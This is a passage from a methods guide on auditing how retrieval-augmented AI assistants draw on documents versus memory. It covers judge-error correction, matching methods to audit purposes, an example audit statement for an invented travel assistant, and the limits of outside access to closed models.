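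The correction is more useful when the auditor already has calibration cases, such as from an earlier audit, but the error rates may have changed since then. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested language models as graders and measured their quality by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of the two models, using the same error rates for both reversed the result, and the interval excluded the true value.

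A small J also magnifies errors, because the correction divides by J. One point of error in the specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 1.7 points when J is 0.55 and by about 9 points when J is 0.10. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval, and measuring it separately for each model before assuming that the error rates carry over. An auditor should also measure and report J again whenever the model, the system prompt or the subject of the questions changes.

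Calibration cannot correct errors in the labels. If the auditor labels the calibration cases by counterfactual substitution, the corrected rate estimates the result that test would have given and has the same limits.

### Matching the method to the purpose

Thunis and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Identification determines whether a source affects the result, assessment measures how important one source is, and apportionment divides the result among all sources. Many audits need only identification or assessment, which are easier than apportionment.

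Checking citations doesn't require shares, because the check is whether the documents support the claim. Xu and colleagues argue that a checker should read all the retrieved passages, not just the cited ones. For example, a cited science-fiction script may explain inertia correctly, but an uncited physics book would be a better source. Their annotators' agreement on where statements came from was 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement. But the annotators compared texts and never varied the model's input, so their agreement is not evidence of what caused the statements.

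Debugging requires measuring the impact of each suspected source on the output. The developer changes one source at a time and reruns the query several times after each change. The impacts need not add up to 100%, since the developer only has to find a change that fixes the error.

Paying document owners is the only one of these purposes that requires a full division. All parties must accept the rule for it in advance, such as Shapley values or Cluster Shapley, an approximation that needs less computation. The contract also has to state whether to set aside a share for memory and instructions before dividing the rest among publishers. Publishers in a scheme such as Google's pilot could check their payments only if they knew these rules and had the data to apply them.

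### A model audit statement

Auditors can explain in a short statement what a figure means and what readers may use it for. The example below is for an invented audit of the travel assistant.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Percentage of dates and prices for which the model repeated the original value after the auditor changed it in the documents |
| Sources | Retrieved documents and parametric memory. The instructions stayed the same throughout. Undecided claims form the residual. |
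| Baseline | The assistant's current model and full system prompt, with the original five documents for each question |
| Method | Counterfactual substitution on 600 questions drawn at random from November's logs, with one claim per question. Dates moved by 2 to 5 years and prices by 10%. |
| Result and interval | 48 of 480 decided claims came from memory, or 10.0% (95% interval 7.6% to 13.0%). The other 120 claims were undecided, so the rate over all 600 could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. |
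| Failed assumptions | The rate should not depend on the size of the change, but it rose to 15% when dates moved by 18 to 40 years. |
| Permitted use | Comparing this assistant with later versions under the same test. The result does not justify flagging individual answers, paying publishers or drawing conclusions about claims without dates or prices. |

The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. The possible range, from 8% to 28%, is much wider, so reporting 10.0% with only its interval would make the result look too certain. The failed assumption limits how the figure should be used, but the figure is still worth keeping because a later audit can repeat the test with the same changes.

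### Limits of access

The evidence behind these methods comes mostly from small models. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters. The open models that Trinh and colleagues used to test attribution methods, and those Afendulev and colleagues used to study self-reports, had at most 32 billion. Reliance on memory rose with size among the Qwen models, but that trend would need testing on a leading commercial model before being applied to it.

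Many closed models also don't provide the probabilities that the best detectors and ContextCite require. An auditor who has only the model's text can still run substitution, deletion and the additivity test by generating new answers and counting them, but this takes more runs and gives noisier results for any single answer.

Even these tests require control of the prompt. The company that runs the assistant can change the retrieved documents while holding the system prompt fixed. An outside publisher usually can't do either, so it has to rely on the company's own audit or on an independent auditor the company gives access to.
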